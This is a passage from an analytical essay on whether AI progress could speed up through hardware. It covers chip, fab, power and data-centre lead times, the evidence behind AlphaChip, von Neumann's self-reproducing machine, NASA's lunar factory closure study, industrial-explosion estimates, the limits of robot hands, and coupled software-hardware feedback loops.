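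A new chip factory takes much longer. VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, studied about 635 factories built from 1990 to 2020. They took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to production, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. chip fab construction is among the slowest in the world*. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists national averages from the same study, including 584 days in Japan, 654 in Taiwan and 736 in the United States. Exyte, an engineering company that builds chip factories, gives a much wider gap of 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the gap to slow permits and to American builders not working around the clock.

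Even in a running factory, each wafer takes months to process. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, said in 2021 that an average wafer took about 12 weeks and an advanced one 14 to 20. Testing the wafer and cutting it into chips takes another one to four weeks. TSMC then joins the chips to their memory in a step called *packaging*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components allows about eight weeks for packaging, final assembly and testing. An advanced chip therefore takes roughly 23 to 32 weeks to make in existing factories, even if the design has no faults and every part is ready.

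AI chips use *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. This memory has to be ready when packaging starts. Almost all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which make it in their own factories while TSMC makes the processors, so memory delays the finished chip only when it is in short supply.

The chips then need a data centre. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at between just over a year and about 3.6 years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest go from empty land to operation in under two years. To estimate opening dates, Epoch AI assumes that the cooling, power equipment and racks of chips take about 150 days to install after a building has its roof.

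Connecting a large site to the American grid can take longer than building the site. Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center* says the connection process took 12 to 18 months in 2022 and now takes four years or more. The process includes studying the extra load, getting approvals, and building lines and substations. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive. Some data centres open sooner because their developers bought sites that already had a connection, applied for one early, or installed their own generators.

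| Stage | Recent duration | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | About 2 years between Nvidia's generations | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei |
| EUV lithography machine | 22 weeks, falling to 15 or 16 | ASML only |
| New chip factory | 19 months in Taiwan, 38 in the United States | TSMC, for nearly all leading AI chips |
| Advanced wafer | 14 to 20 weeks | TSMC |
| High-bandwidth memory | Months, at the same time as the wafer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
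| Packaging, assembly and testing | About 8 weeks | TSMC |
| Data centre | Just over 1 year to 3.6 years | Many builders |
| Large grid connection | 4 years or more in the United States | The local utility and grid operator |

Adding up the column would exaggerate the delay because many of these stages overlap. A company can order transformers and pour foundations while TSMC is still making the chips. The delay depends on the longest sequence of steps that must follow one another. That sequence may take well under a year for a company with a powered site and an order at an existing factory, but a company that needs a new factory or grid connection will usually wait several years.

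### How fast compute has grown

Despite these delays, people have increased the supply of compute very quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had the equivalent of around 20 million H100s by May 2026.

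These figures count chips that the designers have sold or shipped. A delivered chip may take more time to go into service, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The estimates for most chips are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so they describe the trend better than the exact amount.

Growth was much faster in 2023, when quarterly additions rose about sixfold as companies rushed to buy chips after the release of ChatGPT. It shows signs of having slowed further since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Rubin sales begin to count. Either way, compute has been growing exponentially, with no sign of the acceleration that an intelligence explosion would need.

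Part of the growth comes from better chips and part from more chips. The performance of a single chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that rate has continued since 2024, the number of chips must also have grown about 1.6-fold a year to give 2.5-fold growth overall. The proportions vary a lot from quarter to quarter. For example, between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 65 per cent more of the chips it supplies to Google, and the computing power it shipped doubled.

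Some of the improvement in chips will be hard to repeat. Halving the number of digits in each calculation roughly doubles how many calculations a chip can do, but AI developers have already gone from 32 binary digits to 8 or even 4, which leaves little room to go lower.

The largest data centres have grown faster than the total. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. Power has grown more slowly because newer chips do more work per watt.

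### What limits growth in late 2026

The limiting component has changed more than once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the limit in late 2024 and early 2025, when four American chip designers were using nearly all of TSMC's most advanced packaging output. The shortage eased as TSMC expanded its capacity from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. This is an example of how quickly people can remove a bottleneck when the necessary equipment is available and customers will pay.

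The shortage then moved to memory. In May 2026 all three major suppliers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected memory to remain the bottleneck through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the EUV machines they need. But money alone can't speed up memory production by much, because ASML, which makes those machines, is also nearly sold out for 2027.

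The processors themselves have been easier to get. The four designers used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 2025, and most of the rest went into products such as phones and personal computers. AI companies can therefore get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, without waiting for a new factory. But even taking every leading-edge wafer would increase their supply only about ninefold, and further growth would depend on new factories and more lithography machines.

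Production of those machines is growing much more slowly than AI compute. ASML shipped 48 EUV machines in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. ASML (2026) puts its 2026 capacity for the standard type at around 65 machines and plans to increase it by 30 per cent for 2027, to about 85. Each machine works for years, so the total in use keeps rising, and better chips get more computing out of each wafer. Even so, growth of 2.5-fold a year seems unlikely to continue for long on that supply of machines.

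Electricity is a separate problem, because a company can have chips but not enough power to run them. A modern AI chip draws about 1,000 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice as much power as its chips. A million such chips would need about two gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors. New power stations also have to wait for grid connections. At the end of 2025, more than 2,060 gigawatts of American generation and storage projects were waiting to connect, over twice the country's installed capacity. Many of these projects will probably never be built, but grid operators still have to study them.

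People disagree about whether capital is also a limit. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck when introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI computing. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, based on Anthropic's building programme. Investors provided or committed nearly $50 billion of debt for the programme, which Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

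Epoch AI's example is persuasive about the near term, but Google and Broadcom had promised to cover some of the losses if the payments stopped, and smaller companies without such backers may well find it harder to raise money. Capital also becomes a more serious limit the longer growth continues. The amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.5 years, so increasing compute 2.5-fold a year requires spending to grow about 1.9-fold a year. Investment in AI infrastructure was 1.4 per cent of American output in early 2026, and three more years of 1.9-fold growth would bring it to nearly 10 per cent of present output. Epoch AI says that once the leading AI companies have taken a much larger share of existing compute, continued scaling would require "an economic transformation".

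For now, memory and power seem to be tighter limits than money. A lack of demand is not holding the industry back. An analysis in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world could supply was growing three- to fourfold.

### What AI contributes to chip design

AI could help most directly with chip design. The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). It uses reinforcement learning to decide where the large blocks of a chip should go, placing one block at a time, and its score depends on wire length and how crowded the layout becomes. Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that in less than six hours it produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human engineers months. Google has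 since used it for several generations of its own AI chips.

Other researchers disputed the claim. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques and commercial software usually did better. One older technique, simulated annealing, makes random changes to a layout and mostly keeps the ones that improve it. Igor Markov, a chip designer at a company that sells design software, argued in 2024 that the original paper's comparisons were too weak to support its conclusions.

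Goldie, Mirhoseini and their colleague Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had skipped the stage in which the program learns from earlier chips, used far less computing power, and stopped training too soon. The first point is important because learning from experience was supposed to be the method's main advantage. *Nature* investigated the original paper and kept it, with an addendum.

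Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is fairly good evidence that it works. It doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the best alternatives, since outsiders can't run other methods on Google's confidential designs. Even if every claim is correct, AlphaChip speeds up only one part of the design process.

Later work used AI to design the circuits inside the blocks. In a project called PrefixRL, Nvidia researchers used reinforcement learning to design circuits that add numbers. Their best 64-bit adder was as fast as one from standard software and 25 per cent smaller. Nvidia said that its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, contained nearly 13,000 copies of circuits designed by AI. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic tests score the results. It found unnecessary binary digits in a circuit for multiplying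 matrices, and Google planned to use the simplified circuit in a future chip.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company, Ricursive Intelligence, to automate much more of chip design. The work suits AI quite well because a computer can measure a circuit's area and check that the circuit gives the right answers. Progress could therefore be fast, but none of these systems moves wafers through a factory any faster.

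### How much faster design would help

Suppose, for illustration, that a new generation of chips takes five years, one for design and four for building factories and increasing production. If AI makes design ten times faster, that step takes about five weeks, but the whole cycle still takes 4.1 years.

| Change | Design (years) | Building and ramp-up (years) | Whole cycle (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
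| None | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Design is 10 times faster | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Design is instant | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Design is 10 times faster, and planning saves a year of building | 0.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| Design is 10 times faster, and building is twice as fast | 0.1 | 2 | 2.1 |

Once design is ten times faster, it takes only five weeks, so even making it instant would save about a tenth as much time as cutting a year from construction.

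Faster design helps much more when a company can use existing factories. If design takes a year and production takes half a year, a tenfold improvement in design speed cuts the total from 18 months to about seven. An AI system could then try several new designs in the time it takes to build a factory. But these designs would all have to use the manufacturing technology already installed, so the gains would probably shrink after a few rounds.

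Better designs may also increase compute more than faster design work does. If each generation in the five-year example increases compute tenfold, compute grows by about 58 per cent a year. Shortening the cycle to 4.1 years raises this to 75 per cent. If AI also made each generation increase compute 30-fold instead of tenfold, compute would more than double every year, even though building would still take four years of each cycle.

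Some of the physical delay comes from paperwork, queues and poor coordination, and planning could shorten that part. Exyte's figures suggest that an American chip factory could open more than a year sooner with faster permits and night shifts. Grid connections took 12 to 18 months as recently as 2022, so much of the present wait must come from the number and size of the applications. AI could do the load studies faster, find sites with spare power, and help developers order transformers before they need them. It could also help engineers find out why a new factory is producing faulty chips, so that the factory reaches full production sooner.

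Other delays depend on the work itself. Builders can't install delicate machines until the building around them is clean and stable. A wafer has to go through its steps in order. Better scheduling can reduce the time it waits between machines, but each step still takes as long as the chemistry and equipment require. ASML's plan to save six or seven weeks per machine, or about 30 per cent, shows that even complex manufacturing can get considerably faster. But AI could conceivably speed up some design tasks far more, making them hundreds of times faster.

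If people did the construction, Good's machine could keep acquiring new equipment for years. At the recent pace, the amount of compute would grow about a hundredfold in five years. That is extremely fast for heavy industry but slow compared with the software-driven explosion in Chan and colleagues' example, where software improves about 500-fold in 17 months. Compute would grow less than fourfold in those 17 months.

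The hardware part of Good's loop can therefore continue without robots, but cleverer machines would speed it up only modestly unless construction also got faster. People could build somewhat faster with better plans, more money and more workers. But the number of skilled builders and technicians can't double every few months, so a much larger speed-up would require machines that do the building.

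## Could machines build the factories that build machines?

If machines could build more machines, including copies of themselves, there would be no need to wait for human builders and technicians. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of such a machine in the late 1940s, well before Good's paper. He did not explain where the components would come from, which matters most to an engineer.

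### Von Neumann's machine

Von Neumann began with the puzzle of why machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, when animals and plants reproduce and evolution has produced complicated organisms from simple ones. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and any machine that builds another seems to need a full description of it as well as the means to build it.

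In lectures that he gave in 1949, and that Arthur Burks later edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann described a machine with four elements:

- The *constructor* reads a description of any machine and builds it.
- The *copier* duplicates a description without acting on it.
- The *control* switches the constructor and copier on and off in the right order.
- The *description* is a long chain of rigid pieces that works like a punched tape.

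Suppose the description covers the constructor, copier and control. The control has the copier duplicate the description. The constructor then follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and control, and the control attaches the other copy to them. There are now two complete machines, and each can repeat the process.

Copying the description avoids the old objection that a machine's description of itself would have to contain a description of that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's description covers only the other three elements. The machine follows it once as instructions and copies it once, so the description never has to include itself. Cells use DNA in much the same way.

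Von Neumann also thought there was a "critical size" for machines that build machines. Below it, each machine could make only simpler ones, while above it production could become "explosive", with each machine making more capable successors. He guessed that the minimum was in the millions of parts. Ten years later, Good used the phrase "critical size" about mechanical brains rather than construction.

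*Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata* (Burks, 1969) describes his machine floating on a lake among a practically unlimited supply of finished parts, including switches, girders, artificial muscles and welding devices. The machine identifies each part that touches it and picks up the ones it needs. Von Neumann admitted that assuming ready-made parts threw "half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, because it left unexplained how the parts are made. He also set aside the supply of energy. He later replaced the lake with a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, where he could prove his results rigorously.

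Von Neumann had shown that self-reproduction involves no logical contradiction, but his kinematic model assumed a supply of ready-made parts. A chip factory would also be fairly easy to copy if its lithography machines were supplied ready-made, so the result leaves open whether machines could make those parts themselves.

### A factory on the Moon

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group tried to design a self-reproducing factory. In the plan, described in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a spacecraft lands a 100-tonne "seed" factory on the Moon. Robots level the ground, melt soil into paving slabs and put up a roof of solar cells. Mining robots deliver soil to a chemical plant, which extracts the useful elements. Other machines turn these into parts and assemble the parts into more factory. After a year of setting up, the seed makes 100 tonnes of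 its own components each working year.

The study group's best-known claim is that output could reach about a million tonnes a year within ten years and 4 billion tonnes within 18, roughly humanity's entire industrial output at the time. These figures assume that all existing units work together on each new one, which brings new capacity into use sooner. If each unit only builds its own copy, output in the tenth year is 51,200 tonnes. In the study group's table, ten working years take twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory has to stop during the long lunar night.

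The study group did not derive the replication time of one working year either. Freitas and Zachary (1981) call it a trial value and describe their figures for the factory's components as crude estimates. The group's more lasting contribution was its analysis of *closure*, the share of a self-reproducing factory's parts, materials and energy that the factory can supply itself. For full closure, the factory must be able to make every kind of part, in large enough numbers and fast enough. It must also generate its own power and control its own operations.

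Every part a factory can't make calls for another machine, which has parts of its own. Suppose a factory contains 100 kinds of part, the machines that make them add 50 new kinds, the machines that make those add 25, and the additions keep halving. The total levels off at 200, so full closure is possible. If each round added as many new kinds as the one before, the list would never end. The list must end for industry as a whole, since the world's machines and workers make all the world's machines. But Freitas and Zachary noted that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and it could be very large.

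Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had found that factories could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure, although these factories made other products rather than copies of themselves. The remaining "vitamin parts", as engineers called them, included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

The study group calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the chemical elements in its own parts, and found that the last few per cent can require far more soil than the rest. Getting past 90 per cent took between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil for each kilogram of factory. Reaching 100 per cent took 45 kilograms for the group's own design, which used only 18 elements, and 2,984 kilograms for a factory with the 84 elements in a typical mix of American industrial materials. Freitas and Zachary suggested that it might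 be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 per cent and import the rest from Earth.

### What a missing 4 per cent does

Suppose a 100-tonne factory can make 96 per cent of the mass of a copy of itself every year, but has to import the other 4 tonnes as precision parts. Suppose also that the suppliers can never send more than 40 tonnes a year in total.

| End of year | Factories with unlimited imports | Imports needed that year (tonnes) | Factories with 40 tonnes of imports a year |
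|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| 5 | 32 | 64 | 26 |
| 6 | 64 | 128 | 36 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 76 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2,097,152 | 176 |

The limit on imports makes no difference for the first four years. From the fifth year, growth is linear instead of exponential, because the imports are enough for only ten new factories a year. Raising closure to 99 per cent would cut imports to one tonne per factory and allow 40 new factories a year, but it would delay the change to linear growth by only two years.

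If the supply of imports grows, the number of factories can keep growing too, but in the long run only at the same rate. Chips are probably the most important import. They make up a tiny share of a robot's mass, so a robot factory could have 99.9 per cent closure by mass and still be unable to make a single working robot without imported chips. Robots that needed the most advanced chips could not double in number every year for long, because ASML's production of EUV machines is growing much more slowly than that. Robot factories could use chips meant for phones and data centres for a while, or they could switch to simpler chips that older equipment can make.

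On Earth, the scarce input might be human labour. Suppose robots do 96 per cent of the work of making robots and factories, and people do the other 4 per cent. If the people who once did all the work move into the remaining jobs, production can grow 25-fold before workers run out. Reducing the human share to 1 per cent would allow another fourfold growth. Partial automation could therefore transform industry, but growth would eventually stall unless robots kept taking over more of the remaining tasks.

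### From directed workers to robot factories

In an *industrial explosion*, machines that build more machines make physical production grow faster and faster. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast production could grow. They call their work a rough research note and have limited confidence in its methods.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to start by directing human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones, and AI systems would watch what they did, advise them and reorganise whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. They base these figures on how far the best workers and firms already exceed the average. Former office workers moving into manual jobs might also double the workforce. Together these changes would increase physical output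 about tenfold.

That seems optimistic. Some firms are highly productive because they have the best workers or newer equipment, so multiplying the gains counts some of them twice. The extra workers would also need tools and buildings. But even a threefold gain would be enormous by historical standards, and none of it requires better robots. The gain would happen only once, since advice can't make people faster indefinitely.

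Robots would then replace the human workers. A large group of factories would reproduce as a whole, making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the first robots might look like people, because today's equipment suits human bodies, but later ones could take whatever shape worked best.

The last and much more speculative stage is manufacturing by extremely small machines. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and so can absorb materials more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build a modern economy, so Davidson and Hadshar again use fruit flies as a guide to the fastest possible doubling.

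### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently a slip.) If all that output consisted of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. AI control might make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to about a year or less.

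That calculation covers only manufacturing. Power stations and mines generally need more capital than factories for each dollar of value they add, so an economy that had to expand them too would probably double more slowly. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that other types of capital could hold growth back.

The other method is to estimate how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would earn that in five months. But $100,000 is the price of a robot from an existing factory. At larger scale, the robots' earnings would also have to cover new factories, and building them very quickly costs more. Allowing for this lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, though free AI labour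 for design and management might halve it.

The note's main text concludes that the initial doubling time might be about a year, but its appendix concludes with "a few years". The longer figure seems safer because both calculations assume that robots can already do every physical task.

Growth would accelerate as robots became cheaper to make. In many industries, costs halve after total production has doubled a certain number of times. Davidson and Hadshar guess from records of other industries that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before the doubling time halved. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes a year.

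| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Time for the number of robots to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| It never halves | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

At first, a robot population that doubled every year would grow a little more slowly than AI compute does now. But compute is growing partly by taking factories, money and electricity from other uses, which can't go on forever. If robots expanded all of industry, their numbers could keep growing after those sources ran out.

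Davidson and Hadshar also extend the same trend much further, from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion. That many would use about 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth if each needed as much power as a human body. Depending on how quickly costs fell, the number of robots would eventually double in a few days, a few hours, or less than a second. No factory could double in less than a second, which shows how unreliable the trend becomes after 30 doublings. The comparison with fruit flies, which suggests days or weeks, is also weak evidence, but it is based on a real example.

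### Why it would start later than a software explosion

Davidson and Hadshar argue that an industrial explosion would begin after the intelligence explosion, because physical work is harder to automate than AI research. They also expect it to be slower at first, since robots are improving more slowly than AI algorithms and chips. They guess that the price of robots with the same performance takes one to four years to halve. Even with a perfect robot design, a company would still need years to make millions of robots, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI system almost at once.

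This argument is persuasive about the order of events, but they could overlap somewhat, because existing AI could improve factories while software research was still speeding up.

### Hands, sensors and missing data

Better AI would not give today's robots better hands. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* quotes figures on robot hands from the newsletter Construction Physics. An average man can lift at least 20 kilograms with each hand. The hand of NASA's Robonaut 2 could hold 9 kilograms, and a well-known commercial hand could hold only 4. A human hand has around 17,000 touch receptors, while one robot hand was advertised with 17 touch sensors and another had 94. Some of these robots are old (Robonaut 2 dates from around 2010), and sensor count is a crude measure of touch, but a gap this large is hard to close with software.

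Motors are another weak point, because electric motors small enough for a finger produce little force for their weight and tend to waste energy as heat. The British research agency ARIA is paying several groups to develop artificial muscles and electronic skin. AI could help them choose materials and arrange sensors, but simulation is an imperfect test of whether a new skin will survive a month of hard use. Inference Magazine concludes that very good AI would reduce the number of prototypes needed but not eliminate them.

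Robots also have much less training data than language models. Google once ran robot arms around the clock to collect data, but it closed the project. Failed attempts in the real world take time and break things. Researchers can also train robots in simulations, but these are difficult to make realistic enough for delicate work.

One commenter on the article answers that people learn to control an unfamiliar robot remotely within hours, so AI systems clever enough to cause an intelligence explosion ought to manage it too. This is a good reply to the shortage of data. If a person can clean a house through a remotely controlled robot, the robot's body is already good enough for that job and only the control is missing. But the argument doesn't help with jobs that the robot's hands can't do even when a skilled person controls them.

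Factories also do not have to copy the way people work. A lithography machine prints circuits without anything like a hand, and engineers could redesign many products so that simple machines can assemble them. The redesign would take time and new equipment, but robots could then replace human workers without matching every human skill.

### Wear, materials and permission

A factory without people would have to keep running when parts failed. In his 1949 lectures, von Neumann observed that engineers designed computers to stop at the first error so that someone could find the fault, whereas a living body works around most faults and repairs what it can. He thought a system as complicated as an organism would not run for a millisecond if it had to stop for every error. Self-reproducing factories would presumably need to work more like organisms, with spare machines and robots that repair other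 robots.

Wear also slows growth, especially when robots build slowly. If robots build enough to double their number in a year and 10 per cent wear out, their number still grows by 90 per cent. If they build only enough for 15 per cent growth, the same wear cuts growth to 5 per cent, and their number takes 14 years to double instead of five.

Shortages of materials and energy seem less likely to prevent an industrial explosion, although they could delay it. Davidson and Hadshar point out that scarce resources have not stopped past economic growth, because people used them more efficiently, found substitutes or improved mining. A capable physical worker can also be made mostly of common elements such as carbon, oxygen and nitrogen, as the human body is. Davidson and Hadshar think world energy use could grow a thousandfold or more. Carl Shulman has argued in interviews that sunlight could support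 an economy many times larger than today's.

These replies show that the eventual limits are high, but give little information about the next ten years. Opening a copper mine or redesigning a motor takes time even if copper is plentiful in the Earth's crust. The NASA figures suggest that choosing materials carefully helps a great deal, since the design with 18 elements needed far less soil than the one with 84. But nobody has designed an advanced chip factory around a short list of common elements.

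Regulation could cause longer delays than any of these. Governments might refuse permits for robot factories or new power stations, and workers might oppose them. Davidson and Hadshar mostly leave such obstacles out of their estimates. They expect strong incentives to proceed, because cheap physical labour would bring wealth and military power, and a country that held back might fall behind a rival. These incentives could persuade some governments to allow very fast construction, though others might agree to limit it.

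The hardest objection is probably that the supply chain involves so many different tasks. Making a robot takes miners, chemists, toolmakers, truck drivers and people who repair unusual equipment, and a few jobs that robots can't do could limit all the rest. Davidson and Hadshar answer that people would continue to do those jobs during the transition. The example of the 4 per cent human share supports this answer for a time, because production can still expand greatly when people do a small number of the tasks. Growth could continue after that only if robots learned the remaining tasks at least as fast as production increased.

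### Robots in 2026

Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary reported at the time that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc had announced a plant in 1980 where robots would make other robots with about 100 supervisors. The company expected output to grow from $70 million to $300 million in five years with a staff of 200. But a plant like this buys many of its parts, so it is closer to von Neumann's machine in the lake than to a factory with full closure.

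The number of industrial robots worldwide is still growing far more slowly than an industrial explosion would require. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts the total at 5 million in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. Factories installed 603,000 new robots, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026). Together, these figures imply that roughly 180,000 of the new robots, nearly a third, only replaced retired ones.

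Growth in robot installations is uneven. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59 per cent of the world total and 20 per cent more than the year before. Its electronics industry alone installed 96,400. The United States installed 38,400, while installations fell by 14 per cent in Europe and 19 per cent in Japan. If robots started building factories, China would begin with a large advantage.

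These counts don't measure skill. Most industrial robots repeat a narrow task, such as welding or moving parts, in a place engineers have arranged for them. A factory could install thousands more without getting any closer to doing its own repairs. It would be more useful to measure how many hours of human work go into each new robot, including its parts, and how that number changes over time.

Today's slow growth is also only weak evidence about what robots could do with much better AI. Companies buy robots when they expect to save money, and only a small part of industry makes equipment for more industry. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, growth of about 7 per cent a year after 2026. This forecast is for the robot market that companies now expect, in which people still do most of the work that is hard for robots.

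## Do software and hardware improvements together cross the threshold?

Software progress and hardware progress each depend partly on the other. Faster chips let researchers run more experiments, and more efficient software lets a chip company run more automated engineers on the computers it already owns. So the two might keep accelerating together even if software research would slow down on a fixed stock of chips and chip research would slow down with today's software.

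### Two loops that each fade

Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software leads, through its effect on AI researchers, to a further 0.7 per cent improvement in software and a 0.4 per cent improvement in hardware. Likewise, a 1 per cent improvement in hardware leads to a further 0.7 per cent in hardware and 0.4 per cent in software. These numbers are invented. Improvement in either sector alone would fade, because each gain would produce a smaller one. The table starts with a single 1 per cent improvement in software and shows the new gains in each round, in per cent.

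| Round | Software, if hardware never changes | Software, with both loops | Hardware, with both loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

Once the two sectors are improving equally, each receives 0.7 from itself and 0.4 from the other, so gains grow by a factor of 1.1 every round. This factor is the *dominant eigenvalue* of the two-by-two grid of returns, and gains grow whenever it is above 1. Software's gains shrink for the first two rounds before rising, so someone watching only software might conclude too early that the loop was fading.

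In Cunningham and colleagues' quick test for two sectors, the combined loop sustains itself if the product of the cross-effects is larger than the product of the shortfalls. Each sector here falls 0.3 short of sustaining itself, so the product of the shortfalls is 0.09. The product of the cross-effects is 0.16, so the combined loop sustains itself. If software returned only 0.2 to hardware, that product would fall to 0.08 and the gains would eventually die away. Better chips could therefore help software a great deal and still not be enough, if automated engineers could do little to improve chips.

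Their own two sectors, algorithms for training AI systems and algorithms for running them, are both software. They warn that the returns can change along the way. If more efficient running stopped helping research on training, running costs could fall faster and faster without the systems' abilities improving any faster.

The same arithmetic applies to companies that learn from one another. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, imagines three laboratories. Each one's self-improvement loop would fade on its own, but together they cross the threshold because discoveries spread easily between them. In his simulation, they go from human-level AI to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years. Three secretive laboratories take 6.1 years, even with 25 per cent more research effort. He chose the numbers to show the mechanism, not to make a forecast.

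### A network of research sectors

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this reasoning to a whole economy. Their model has a technological loop, in which progress in one research sector makes research in the others more productive. It also has an economic loop, in which AI workers raise output and people spend some of the extra output on more compute, which runs more AI workers. Growth is "explosive" if the growth rate keeps rising. This happens when the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, which in the model means that the dominant eigenvalue is above 1.

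*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a plain summary by the same economists, lists the quantities needed to apply the condition: labour's share of income, the returns to research in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. The economists take the returns to research from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and from a 2024 paper on algorithmic progress in language models. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive when that share reaches only 13 per cent.

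A simplified calculation shows how the figure can be so low. Suppose AI does every task and AI labour grows by 1 per cent. Software research then improves software by 1 per cent. Hardware research improves hardware by 5 per cent, because between 1971 and 2014 chip research rose eighteenfold, or just over four doublings, while transistor counts doubled about 21 times. Production rises by 1 per cent once investment in buildings and machines has caught up, and research in the rest of the economy adds perhaps another 0.5 per cent. If spending on compute rises in proportion to output, these gains together increase AI labour by a further 7.5 per cent. If AI does only a fraction of the tasks, this further increase shrinks in proportion, falling to 1 per cent when AI does a little over 13 per cent of tasks.

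The table shows the combined factor under different assumptions. Growth is explosive when the factor is above 1. In the last three rows, the return to software research is 0.7, so software improvements alone would fade.

| Software research done by AI | Hardware research done by AI | Other work done by AI | Return to software research | Combined factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 1 | 1.0 |
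| All | None | None | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All | None | 5% | 0.7 | 0.775 |
| All | 5% | 5% | 0.7 | 1.025 |

Automating 5 per cent of hardware research is decisive in the last row. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that automating a task in hardware research contributes several times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in production. In their simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research combined with 5 per cent automation elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years.

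In that simulation, people still do 95 per cent of the work outside software, so it does not involve many robots. But the high return to hardware research depended partly on the new factories that chip companies kept building over those decades to make each generation of chips. The historical figures include the results of that construction. A sudden increase in automated chip designers might not bring the same return unless factory construction kept pace. Six years is also too short to build two American chip factories one after the other, at the 38 months each that Exyte reports.

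Davidson and colleagues accept that physical limits on building compute will affect how fast this happens. They also say that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach the point where the equations give infinite output. Even below the threshold, the effects could be large. In their model, automating 8 per cent of tasks is enough to double steady growth. A loop that returns half of every gain eventually doubles the original gain (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on), and one that returns nine-tenths multiplies it by ten.

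### Tasks that hold back the rest

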